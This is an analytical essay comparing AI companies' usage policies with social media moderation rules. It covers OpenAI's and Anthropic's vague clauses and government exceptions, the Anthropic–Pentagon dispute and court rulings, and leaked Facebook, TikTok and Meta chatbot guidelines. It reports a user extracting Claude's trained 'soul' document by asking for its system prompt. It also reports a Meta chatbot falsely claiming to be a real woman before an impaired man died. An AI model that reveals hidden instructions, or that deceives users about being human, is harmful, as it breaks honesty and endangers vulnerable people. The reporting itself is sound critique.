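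According to the developer, the lawyers accepted the app on the condition that it carry a disclaimer, give only general information, make no health recommendations, and store no personal data. This is one person's paraphrase of an email, so OpenAI may have put it differently. If the paraphrase is accurate, no one could have inferred the ban on storing data from the clause on the website. The November 2026 text created another problem for such an app, because calling the model a doctor may imply a credential.

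Larger companies have lawyers to interpret the wording, but that also costs money. Baker Donelson advised clients to review their current and planned uses of AI, rewrite internal policies and disclaimers, and train employees continuously.

Vague wording can also spread from one company's policy to another's. The acceptable use policy of Writer, another AI platform, has a clause on legal, medical and financial advice that is almost identical to the one quoted on OpenAI's forum. Writer's version omits the word "tailored," so read literally, it would require a professional to check even a general article about blood pressure. The similarity suggests copying, though both companies may have adapted a common source.

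Reviewers have trouble for a different reason. When they read a chat about answering an eviction notice, they can't tell whether a lawyer will check the reply, or whether the user is the tenant or an unlicensed adviser who will charge the tenant for it. Facebook's Dave Willner wanted rules that reviewers could apply using only the information in front of them, and they couldn't apply the October clause that way. The November clause is easier to apply because it describes a product, much as OpenAI's 2021 rules did, and a reviewer can open the product and see what it offers.

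### What studies of vagueness have measured

The broadest evidence on AI companies comes from Davidson and colleagues, who compared the terms of five providers. They started with Anthropic's terms, which were the most comprehensive, and listed each clause in a table. They then checked the other four companies' documents against the table and added any clauses that Anthropic lacked. Anthropic's terms covered all 15 of the resulting general categories, OpenAI's covered 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's 8 and xAI's 7.

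The researchers took these categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's headings, which favors those two companies. Coverage is also a poor measure of clarity. Google had clauses in most categories, but the researchers found only a few specific ones in each and described its terms as broad and vague.

Davidson and colleagues were especially interested in "regulatory gray areas," where the terms leave researchers unsure whether legitimate work is allowed. OpenAI, for example, bars predicting that someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling." A team studying how extremists' online messages precede violence would have to decide whether analyzing those messages counts as profiling. Psychologists who deceive participants as part of an approved experiment face a similar question under Anthropic's rules on deceptive techniques.

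Some of the paper's other examples are strict rather than vague. Anthropic prohibits systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and most readers would agree that this rules out a study of how happy a town's residents sound online. Such a study would need an exemption rather than better definitions. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

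They judged vagueness from their own readings, and they acknowledge that interviews with affected researchers would help validate those judgments. A more direct measure would be how often readers disagree about how a policy applies to a fixed set of requests, like those used to detect category drift. Measured this way, a short policy might be clearer than a long one.

Social media companies have not solved the problem despite their longer experience. Schaffner and colleagues studied the moderation policies of 43 platforms that host users' content. According to Gao and colleagues' summary, most of the policies set out the platform's goals, criteria and practices, but did not clearly define what the platform moderates and offered no appeal for most decisions. Gao and colleagues used the same four questions in their own study of AI tools: what the company moderates, why, how, and who is responsible.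 They found gaps in practical detail there too.

The two studies used a similar framework, so their agreement is informative. But neither shows how often users misunderstand the rules or how consistently reviewers apply them.

### Whether precise guidance elsewhere makes up for a vague text

A company could defend a vague public clause by saying that other documents, including its reviewers' internal guidelines, supply the details. A user who doubts that ChatGPT still answers medical questions can also ask it one.

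But the other documents may conflict with one another. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, and said that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Davidson and colleagues thought this somewhat at odds with the service terms, which say that OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Someone trying to interpret the October clause would have become more cautious after reading the service terms, but less cautious after looking at the new product.

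Guidance may also be hard to find. The longevity app's developer got an answer by email, and competitors with the same question could learn of it only because the developer chose to post it. Davidson and colleagues found that OpenAI required its approval for national security uses but provided no direct link for requesting it.

Companies sometimes publish more detail, as OpenAI did in March 2026 with safety policies for developers of products for teenagers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) lists six subjects they cover, including graphic violence and dangerous challenges. The same report notes that the policies do not reflect the full extent of OpenAI's internal policies, so a developer who follows them may still break an unpublished rule.

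Singhal's public post on X clearly described what ChatGPT would do, but left open whether a person who asked for tailored advice had broken the terms. OpenAI took almost 13 months to answer that in the policy itself. The November revision added only a few words to name the people it applied to, and it disclosed nothing that would help anyone evade the rule. In this case, neither the number of unforeseen uses nor the risk of evasion can explain why the earlier text was so unclear about whom it covered.

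## Military and police customers and the exceptions made for them

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy listed "military and warfare" as an example of prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm. That day, OpenAI rewrote the policy, deleting the phrase but keeping a ban on developing or using weapons. In the changelog, OpenAI called the new text "clearer" and did not mention the deletion. The Intercept reported the change two days later.

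The deletion loosened the policy as well as clarifying it. The old text arguably barred an army hospital from using ChatGPT to schedule its nurses, because the hospital was part of the military. The new text allowed this, though both versions prohibited using ChatGPT to design a mortar. OpenAI said it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and wanted to make clear that it allowed such projects.

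In place of its earlier ban, OpenAI's universal policies of October 2025 required the company's review and approval for national security or intelligence purposes. The November 2026 text adds law enforcement, so a police department that wants to summarize witness statements now needs approval first. OpenAI described this change as incorporating existing principles, but a department that had read only the earlier usage policies would not have known of the requirement.

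The current text also has a section on "OpenAI-approved use," which lets the company grant specific partners case-by-case exceptions to "certain restrictions." OpenAI doesn't list those restrictions. The policy still bans weapons development, procurement and use, but it requires approved customers to preserve human judgment over "the use of force," so OpenAI evidently expects some of them to use force. The policy also rules out mass domestic surveillance and attempts to evade legal oversight. These limits come from a separate set of principles, which OpenAI announced in *Government national security partnerships* after consulting David Kris, a national security expert.

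### Anthropic's universal rules and its government contracts

Anthropic's public policy is stricter about this work. Its "universal" standards prohibit using Claude to design weapons, operate targeting software, or track people without their consent, including for "battlefield management." They also prohibit using it to decide or suggest whom the police should investigate, charge or arrest. A detective could not ask Claude which of 30 burglary suspects to investigate first, though police may use it for legal research.

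But near the top of the same document, Anthropic says it "may enter into contracts with certain governmental customers that tailor use restrictions" to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities." It can do this only if the contract's restrictions and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment." The universal standards therefore apply to everyone except governments that have agreed on different terms with Anthropic. The clause isn't limited to militaries, so a police force might also qualify.

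A lawsuit revealed more about one set of tailored terms. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the policy that applied to the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The table compares those terms with the current public policy.

| Use | Public policy, November 2026 | Pentagon terms, January 2026 |
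|---|---|---|
| Breaking into an opponent's network | Prohibited without the owner's authorization | Offensive cyber operations permitted |
| Foreign intelligence work | Prohibited where it tracks people without consent | Analysis and some collection permitted |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its terms with the Pentagon. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security customers, and Anthropic could not see the prompts. A monitoring tool scored each prompt for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the tool could not block anything. The last two prohibitions in the table therefore depended on the Pentagon choosing to comply.

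### How the Pentagon dispute began

For more than a year the arrangement caused little trouble. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents about that agreement and similar ones with Google, OpenAI and xAI. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting." The Intercept had to sue to obtain the documents, and many were heavily redacted.

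In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all of its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Anthropic objected to surveillance for a different reason, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Better models could eventually remove the objection about reliability, but they would make the surveillance concern more serious.

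On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential.

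Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose." The formal determination is dated March 3. The following morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

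OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* lists the deal's three "red lines", which bar mass surveillance of Americans, certain uses in autonomous weapons, and certain high-stakes automated decisions. They resemble Anthropic's two, but the weapons limit applies only where law or policy requires human control of the weapon, and the limit on automated decisions applies only where a decision requires human approval.

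The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* relies on existing law. It requires testing of autonomous systems under a Pentagon directive and bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities," meaning the surveillance laws it cites. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted its two limits to apply even to lawful uses. OpenAI's limits might loosen if Congress or the Pentagon relaxed the underlying rules, although the contract cites the 2023 version of the directive, which could keep that standard in place even if the directive changed.

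### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it fair process, and exceeded its authority under the statute. One of the two statutes Hegseth used, written in 2010, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system.

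The district court gave particular weight to the technical evidence. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. But Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A new version must entirely replace the old one, and the department and its cloud providers test each version before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

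The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a future model before delivering it. Lin noticed that this undercut the government's account of the dispute. If the danger was hidden tampering, Anthropic could not have removed it by signing the contract the Pentagon wanted.

The appeals court in Washington disagreed, upholding the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. In April it had declined to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) treats the exclusion as following Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual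 prohibitions.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform authorized tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. At the May hearing, Katsas had called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those remarks apply equally to the models that replaced Claude, so unpredictability alone cannot justify excluding one company, and the government's case against Anthropic in particular depends on distrust of the vendor.

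The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. On October 13 Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

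Anthropic's case in the D.C. Circuit was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Those three reversals don't show how often the full court let similar rulings stand.

Both decisions apply for now. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work. But Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A company that builds fighter jets can therefore use Claude for its payroll but not for its Pentagon contract. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads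 off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department was close to finishing moving its classified work off Claude.

### Cross-check and newsworthiness at Facebook

Facebook also made exceptions, though mainly for people who posted on its platform. It introduced its newsworthiness exemption in October 2016, after the dispute over the napalm photograph. In September 2019 the company announced that it would generally treat politicians' posts as newsworthy. It dropped that presumption in June 2021, after the Oversight Board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension. Meta counted 68 newsworthiness exceptions in the year that followed, 13 of them for politicians.

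The cross-check program covered far more posts. Facebook could remove an ordinary user's post as soon as its systems or reviewers flagged it, but a flagged post by someone on a cross-check list usually stayed up until other staff had also reviewed it.

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* described the program using internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen had copied. Its lists included at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Some were effectively immune from penalties, and Facebook reviewed only a small part of the material the program was supposed to send for a second look. In 2019 the footballer Neymar posted naked pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape, and tens of millions of people saw them before Facebook took them down. In an internal review that year, Facebook staff admitted, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly."

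The Oversight Board published its opinion on cross-check in December 2022. It accepted that a second review could be useful, since Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day and a 1 percent error rate would mean a million mistakes. A journalist or human rights campaigner whose post Meta wrongly removes may lose an audience at a critical moment. But the Board concluded that Meta had designed the program mainly around its business interests. Harmful posts could spread while they awaited a decision, which took more than five days on average and about 12 days for users in the United States. The Board made 32 recommendations, including separate lists for commercial partners and for people whose speech matters to human rights. Meta agreed to carry out 26 of them, many only in part.

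Facebook rarely used its published exception, but a procedure that users knew little about affected millions of accounts. Someone who studied only Facebook's public rules would have looked for favoritism in the exception and missed the procedure.

### Exceptions for power and exceptions for purpose

The fourth prediction was that governments, major customers or prominent people would get permissions or procedures that others would not get for the same conduct. Both AI companies' policies match it. Suppose a private security firm and an intelligence agency each want to use Claude to track a group of foreign hackers through their communications. Anthropic's public policy bars the firm from tracking people without their consent, but the Pentagon's terms would probably allow the agency to do it. OpenAI likewise reserves its exceptions for "specific partners."

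The agency and the firm arguably aren't doing the same thing, because the law authorizes only the agency to spy. Anthropic's clause supports that reading, since it ties exceptions to a customer's legal authorities. Cross-check is harder to defend on legal grounds, because no law gave Neymar a right to publish those pictures. So the prediction holds, but some of the evidence for it reflects legal authority more than influence.

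Less powerful customers can also get some exceptions. Security researchers and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's verification programs. These programs change what the model's filters block, but Anthropic doesn't describe them as changing what the usage policy prohibits.

The AI companies have also been more open than Facebook about having exceptions, and both now mention them in their public policies. They are less open about the terms of those exceptions. Outsiders learned about Facebook's cross-check program from a leak, and about the Pentagon contracts from lawsuits and selected excerpts that OpenAI published.

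Anthropic refused its most powerful customer the last two exceptions it demanded, which limits the prediction. The refusal is also evidence against the seventh prediction, that rules loosen under political or commercial pressure, because the pressure was documented before the outcome and the two rules stayed the same. But Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions during the talks, so the pressure had some effect.

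Facebook's history is a poor guide to what happened next. A politician who gets special treatment from a platform is one speaker among many and usually has no contract to cancel. A platform that enforces its rules against a head of state may face hostile legislation or lose access to a country, but those penalties take time. The Pentagon was negotiating as a buyer, and the official who wanted the product could also declare its maker a security risk.

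The penalty was also much larger than the contract. Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, while the company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. Even $2 billion would be ten times the contract's maximum value. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. A company that sees those figures may accept "all lawful uses" without arguing, and the public would then see no dispute.

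### Whether private companies should set these limits

Hegseth objected mainly on democratic grounds. He accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations and wrote that unelected technology executives should not determine what the armed forces do. Voters cannot remove Amodei the way they can remove a president who misuses AI. OpenAI concedes part of this point in its national security principles, stating that it "is not elected and is not a government oversight body." It also warns that giving powerful AI to any government risks concentrating power.

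The America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, raised a practical objection as well. In its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a problem arises when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful uses after the military has come to depend on it. Michael gave an example in a court declaration, saying that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. A commander under attack may not have time to make that call.

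Anthropic's defenders can answer that a limit agreed in advance is different from a veto. The company could not see or stop what the Pentagon did with Claude, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage restrictions. The telephone call would have allowed something the contract otherwise prohibited, so removing that option would have left the Pentagon with less flexibility. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from.

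The developer may also know more about how its product fails. If a manufacturer warns that a helicopter cannot fly safely in icy conditions, few people would accuse it of trying to make military decisions. This is a good argument for the limit on autonomous weapons, because Anthropic based that limit on testing. It is weaker for the limit on surveillance, because Anthropic's main concern there was that the system might work well.

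A company's terms are poor protection for people's rights against mass surveillance. Anthropic can change its terms at any time, and OpenAI deleted its military ban without announcing the change. A customer can also switch to a developer with fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did. Legislation would bind every supplier and every agency. Until Congress acts, "all lawful uses" includes uses that lawmakers did not anticipate, though a company that objects can at least decline to supply its AI for them.

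Lin held that the Pentagon was free to pick another vendor, and even Thayer accepts that a company may refuse the work. The two courts disagreed about whether the government may also treat the refusal as evidence that the company is dangerous. If it may, private limits on military use will last only at companies that can withstand the consequences.

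## Leaked internal guidelines at Facebook, TikTok and Meta AI

Technology companies keep the terms of their government contracts private, and most also withhold the guidelines that their reviewers and contractors follow. Much of what outsiders know about those guidelines comes from leaks.

### Facebook's manual for contractors

In February 2012 a freelance worker gave the news site Gawker a document titled "Abuse Standards 6.1: Operation Manual for Live Content Moderators." The worker came from oDesk, an online marketplace whose freelancers reviewed posts that Facebook users had reported. A reviewer could confirm the report and delete the post, "unconfirm" it and leave the post up, or escalate it to Facebook's own staff.

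Social Media Collective's *The dirty job of keeping Facebook clean* (2012) compared the manual with the public Community Standards. Facebook publicly said it would remove anything "inappropriately sexual." Under the manual, reviewers deleted obvious sexual activity, including in cartoons and art, even when hands or clothes hid the naked parts. Kissing and groping could stay, including by same-sex couples.

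Users could hardly have guessed some of the other rules from the general language of the Community Standards. Reviewers removed pictures of sleeping people with drawings on their faces, but allowed pictures of marijuana unless someone was offering it for sale. The digital rights group EFF noted that they also allowed crushed heads and limbs "so long as no insides are showing." Under the heading "international compliance," Facebook banned maps of Kurdistan, images of burning Turkish flags, and support for the PKK, a Kurdish militant group. These bans followed Turkey's objections to Kurdish separatism.

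Gawker soon received version 6.2 as well, presumably from Facebook. Facebook fired the firm that had written the manual but kept its own rules private for another six years.

### The Facebook Files and the hate speech slides

In May 2017 *The Guardian* reported on more than 100 of Facebook's training manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts. According to the report, which The Irish Times reprinted as *Facebook’s secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence*, moderators often had about ten seconds to make a decision.

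Facebook's rules on threats attracted particular attention. Reviewers deleted "Someone shoot Trump" because heads of state belonged to a protected category. They could leave up "I hope someone kills you," or advice on how to break a woman's neck, because Facebook did not consider these credible threats. According to the leaked documents, people often use violent language to express frustration, so a threat becomes credible only when specific details suggest a plan.

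That reasoning resembles the earlier test by Jud Hoffman's team, which looked for a time, a place, a method and a target. The advice about breaking a neck includes a method but no named target, time or place, so the test would allow it. A reviewer can apply this test in ten seconds, but a woman who finds the remark under her photograph may reasonably feel threatened.

The two leaks also show a change that the public text did not record. The 2012 manual made "no exceptions for news or awareness-related content" in its rules on graphic material. By 2017, reviewers could leave up videos of violent deaths, marked as disturbing and hidden from minors, because the footage might draw attention to war crimes or mental illness. The leaks are five years apart and do not show when or why Facebook changed the rule.

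The 2017 files also contained the exception Facebook wrote after the napalm photograph dispute. Under guidelines named "terror of war," reviewers could allow newsworthy images that showed nudity, but not images of naked children in the context of the Holocaust. Facebook had told the public that it would allow more newsworthy material but had not said what the limits were.

A month later, ProPublica published Facebook's training material on hate speech, including the slide showing that its rules protected white men but not black children. ProPublica also described two posts that show how the rule worked. Clay Higgins, a US congressman, wrote of "radicalized" Muslims, "Kill them all," and Facebook left the post up. Didi Delgado, a poet and Black Lives Matter activist, wrote that all white people are racist, and Facebook removed her post and disabled her account for seven days.

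Reviewers protected a group only if every trait that defined it was on Facebook's list of protected traits. Being radicalized was not on the list, so radicalized Muslims were an unprotected "subset." A person familiar with the decision told ProPublica that Facebook had left subsets unprotected because some of them, such as female drivers, did not seem especially sensitive. Reviewers then had to apply a rule written with such mild examples in mind to a call for killing.

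Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, replied that the rules "do not always lead to perfect outcomes" because they apply to people with very different ideas of what is acceptable. The BBC's *Leaks 'expose peculiar Facebook moderation policy'* reported that *The Guardian*'s documents closely resembled those then in use, so Facebook could not easily dismiss them as obsolete. Facebook published its reviewers' guidelines in April 2018 but did not give age even partial protection until March 2020.

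### TikTok's hidden levels of visibility

TikTok's rules leaked in three stages. In September 2019 *The Guardian* reported that TikTok told moderators to censor videos mentioning Tiananmen Square, Tibetan independence or Falun Gong, a religious group banned in China. That November the German news site netzpolitik.org published excerpts from the moderation rules in *Cheerfulness and censorship*. In March 2020 *The Intercept* published two more documents in *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor*.

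Facebook's leaked rules mostly concerned whether a post stayed up. TikTok's moderators could also limit who saw it:

- "deletion" removed the video
- "visible to self" hid it from everyone except the person who had posted it
- "not for feed" and "not recommend" kept it out of the main feed, where most people find videos
- "risk" labels restricted it in particular countries

A user whose video was marked "visible to self" could still play it, and might conclude that nobody liked it. The leaks therefore revealed undisclosed penalties as well as undisclosed prohibitions. The only measures TikTok confirmed were deletion, "visible to self" and the risk labels.

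One TikTok document that The Intercept obtained listed reasons to keep a video out of the main feed, including "abnormal body shape," "too many wrinkles" and a crack in the wall of the user's home. The stated concern was that such videos could reduce the share of new users who stayed with the app. Josh Gartner, a TikTok spokesman, instead called the rules an early attempt to prevent bullying, but the document does not mention bullying.

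The other document listed 64 livestream infractions and the penalty for each. Harming "national honor" led to a permanent ban, and promoting a TikTok competitor could too. Degrading people because of their disability or ethnicity led to a one-month suspension. TikTok's public guidelines mentioned neither national honor nor competitors, and users could not have learned from them that promoting a competitor could bring a harsher penalty than racism.

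Internal guidelines can be short and unclear. A source at TikTok told netzpolitik.org that the company's rules fit in a table a few pages long, and the site found them confusingly vague, even for moderators. A company can therefore hide important distinctions from users and still give its reviewers little help.

The same source said TikTok changed its rules after *The Guardian*'s report and cited the bad press to employees. The company dropped a near-total ban on criticizing political systems. It no longer restricted all protest footage, but moderators could still keep a demonstration out of the feed if it might involve violent conflict. Moderators had used the label "Islam Offence" for videos such as one of two men kissing. TikTok renamed the label "Risk 3.4" and kept restricting those videos in Islamic countries.

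TikTok told *The Guardian* that it had made these changes in May 2019, four months before the leak, but later told netzpolitik.org that it had made them "much earlier." If either date is right, the leaked rules were already out of date, and the leak did not cause the revision. The source's account of what managers told staff is better evidence of a cause, but it comes from one anonymous person.

TikTok had a similar disagreement with The Intercept, whose sources said both documents were in use until at least late 2019. Gartner said the rules on appearance were no longer in use when The Intercept obtained them. Both statements could be true if TikTok dropped the rules that winter.

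### Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards"

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards." It defined which replies employees and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

The standards covered what the chatbot could say, so they were closer to a private model specification than to a usage policy. They also resembled the manual that Facebook's contractors used in 2012, because in both cases outside workers compared examples with written rules. The 2012 contractors decided what happened to a user's post, whereas Meta's AI contractors helped shape what a model would later write.

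The standards relied heavily on examples. An entry might give a sample prompt with one reply or picture that Meta considered acceptable and one that it considered unacceptable.

| Request | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift topless, covering herself with her hands | Swift holding an enormous fish | The topless picture |
| "Kids fighting" | A boy punching a girl in the face | One small girl impaling another |
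| "Man disemboweling a woman" | A man threatening a woman with a chainsaw | The attack itself |
| An article falsely saying that a British royal has a sexually transmitted infection | The article with a statement that the claim is untrue | The article without that statement |

Examples make a rule easier to apply. Two contractors who might disagree about whether a picture is "too violent" can both see whether the chainsaw has touched anyone. The standards also stated that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable." Such a minimum can be a poor guide for training, because if contractors accept every reply just inside the line, the model may not learn to stay further from it.

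The passages on children caused the most outrage. Meta's standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." They permitted compliments on a child's body, including an eight-year-old's in one example, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes another rule that barred chatbots from describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay.

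Like Facebook's early rule-writers, the drafters wanted tests a reviewer could apply, but that does not explain where they drew the line. A ban on romantic conversation with anyone under 18 would have been simpler to apply and protected children better.

Other passages were also more permissive than most users would have expected. Meta prohibited its assistant from using hate speech, but let it write statements demeaning people for their protected characteristics, including a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people. The assistant could not give definitive medical advice using phrases such as "I recommend," but it could say that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, because Meta had "no policy requirement for information to be accurate."

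The document also placed no restriction on chatbots claiming to be real people or suggesting that users meet them. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints a second report, about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey whose mental abilities had declined after a stroke. He exchanged messages with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie," which repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train there, and he died three days later.

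### Meta's response and the consequences so far

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, confirmed that the document was authentic. He called the examples involving children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He said the company's policies prohibited sexualized roleplay between adults and minors, but conceded that Meta had enforced them inconsistently.

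It seems unlikely that four sets of approvers all missed passages that so plainly contradicted company policy, although people who approve a 200-page document may not read every example. Two people familiar with the meetings told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg had complained in 2024 that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Their account suggests a commercial reason why Meta's staff might have chosen permissive rules in general, but it does not establish that Zuckerberg knew about the passages on children.

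Meta revised the document but kept the provisions that allowed false information and romantic roleplay with adults, which Reuters had also questioned. It declined to release the revised version. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter found that Big sis Billie was still flirting with users and proposing dates.

In a letter to Zuckerberg, Senator Edward J. Markey treated the Reuters report as evidence that Meta had no regard for child safety. He had already written to the company about its chatbots in September 2023. In the new letter, he wrote that Meta had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public. Reuters reported that Meta revised them slightly earlier, after its reporter asked questions but before the article appeared, so outside attention prompted the change in either case.

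Meta and OpenAI added rules for teenagers' use of chatbots soon afterward. The leak was only one source of pressure, especially at OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, had just sued OpenAI.

In August 2026 the California Attorney General announced the largest legal settlement over Meta's treatment of children, a proposed agreement between the company and a coalition of 51 attorneys general. The attorneys general alleged that features of Instagram and Facebook drove children and teenagers to use the services compulsively. PBS put the settlement's value at $17 billion. The states had sued in 2023, about two years before the chatbot standards leaked, so the settlement is not evidence of the leak's effects.

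### Why detailed guidelines look bad

Public rules can stop at principles that few people dispute, such as removing inappropriate sexual material. But a reviewer has to decide whether a photograph of a woman breastfeeding counts. Facebook had to put an answer in writing, though almost any answer would have offended someone. In 2012 its answer depended on whether the photograph showed a nipple clearly.

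Social Media Collective compared this to film ratings. The makers of *American Pie* won a milder rating by cutting a sex scene with a pie from four thrusts to two. A ratings board has to draw such lines somewhere, and they sound absurd when stated. *Here’s What Facebook Won’t Let You Post* reports that Facebook expected ridicule even when it released its rules voluntarily, and quotes a ban on videos of people tossing or shaking infants by their limbs.

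Journalists also choose the strangest lines from long documents, so readers see few of the ordinary rules. Writing about the Facebook Files in an essay that Data & Society republished in 2017, the scholar Tarleton Gillespie argued that no detailed guidelines could look good, because moderators have to judge material that is ugly, ambiguous and often intended to evade the rules.

This is a fair defense of some of the leaked rules. Facebook's rule that reviewers could let users call migrants "filthy" but not "filth" sounded ridiculous, but any boundary between an insult and dehumanizing language will separate some very similar phrases. It is a poor defense of TikTok's rule on wrinkles, which did not apply a public principle to a difficult case. It also doesn't excuse Meta's passages on children, because that case was easy and Meta dropped the passages as soon as a reporter asked about them.

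AI guidelines can also embarrass a company in a way that platform guidelines usually don't, because the offensive examples in Facebook's manuals were things strangers might post, while those in Meta's standards were things its own product might write. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling material is morally and technically different from producing it, though the law on the question is unsettled. Facebook could defend leaving up a racist argument as respect for its users' freedom of speech. Meta had a harder time explaining why its assistant should write one, and it did not comment on that example.

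Gillespie had his own objections to Facebook's rules, but he thought it mattered more that someone had to leak them. A small team had decided what billions of people could say, and users could not comment on the rules or even read them.

### The document inside Claude

The next leak came from a model's output rather than from a disgruntled worker. In November 2025, on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a user named Richard Weiss tried to make the model repeat its system prompt, the instructions a company places ahead of a conversation. Some of the answers included a section called "soul_overview" that was not part of the prompt.

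Models often invent text when asked for hidden instructions, so Weiss generated the passage ten times. The only difference he found was one missing parenthetical, which suggested that the model had memorized the text in training. The full text ran to 14,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, according to Willison's *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (2025). Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* reported that Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, then confirmed that it was "based on a real document" used to train Claude.

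A company can dismiss a contractor who copies a manual, but it has less control over a document it trains into a model, because anyone with access to the model can try to extract the text.

The extracted text described Claude's intended character and values at length, and it embarrassed Anthropic much less than the chatbot standards had embarrassed Meta. One likely reason is that it consisted mainly of principles and reasons, rather than a list of acceptable replies to children that the company would have to defend. Anthropic's more specific guidelines, which the published constitution mentions, would be more comparable to Meta's standards.

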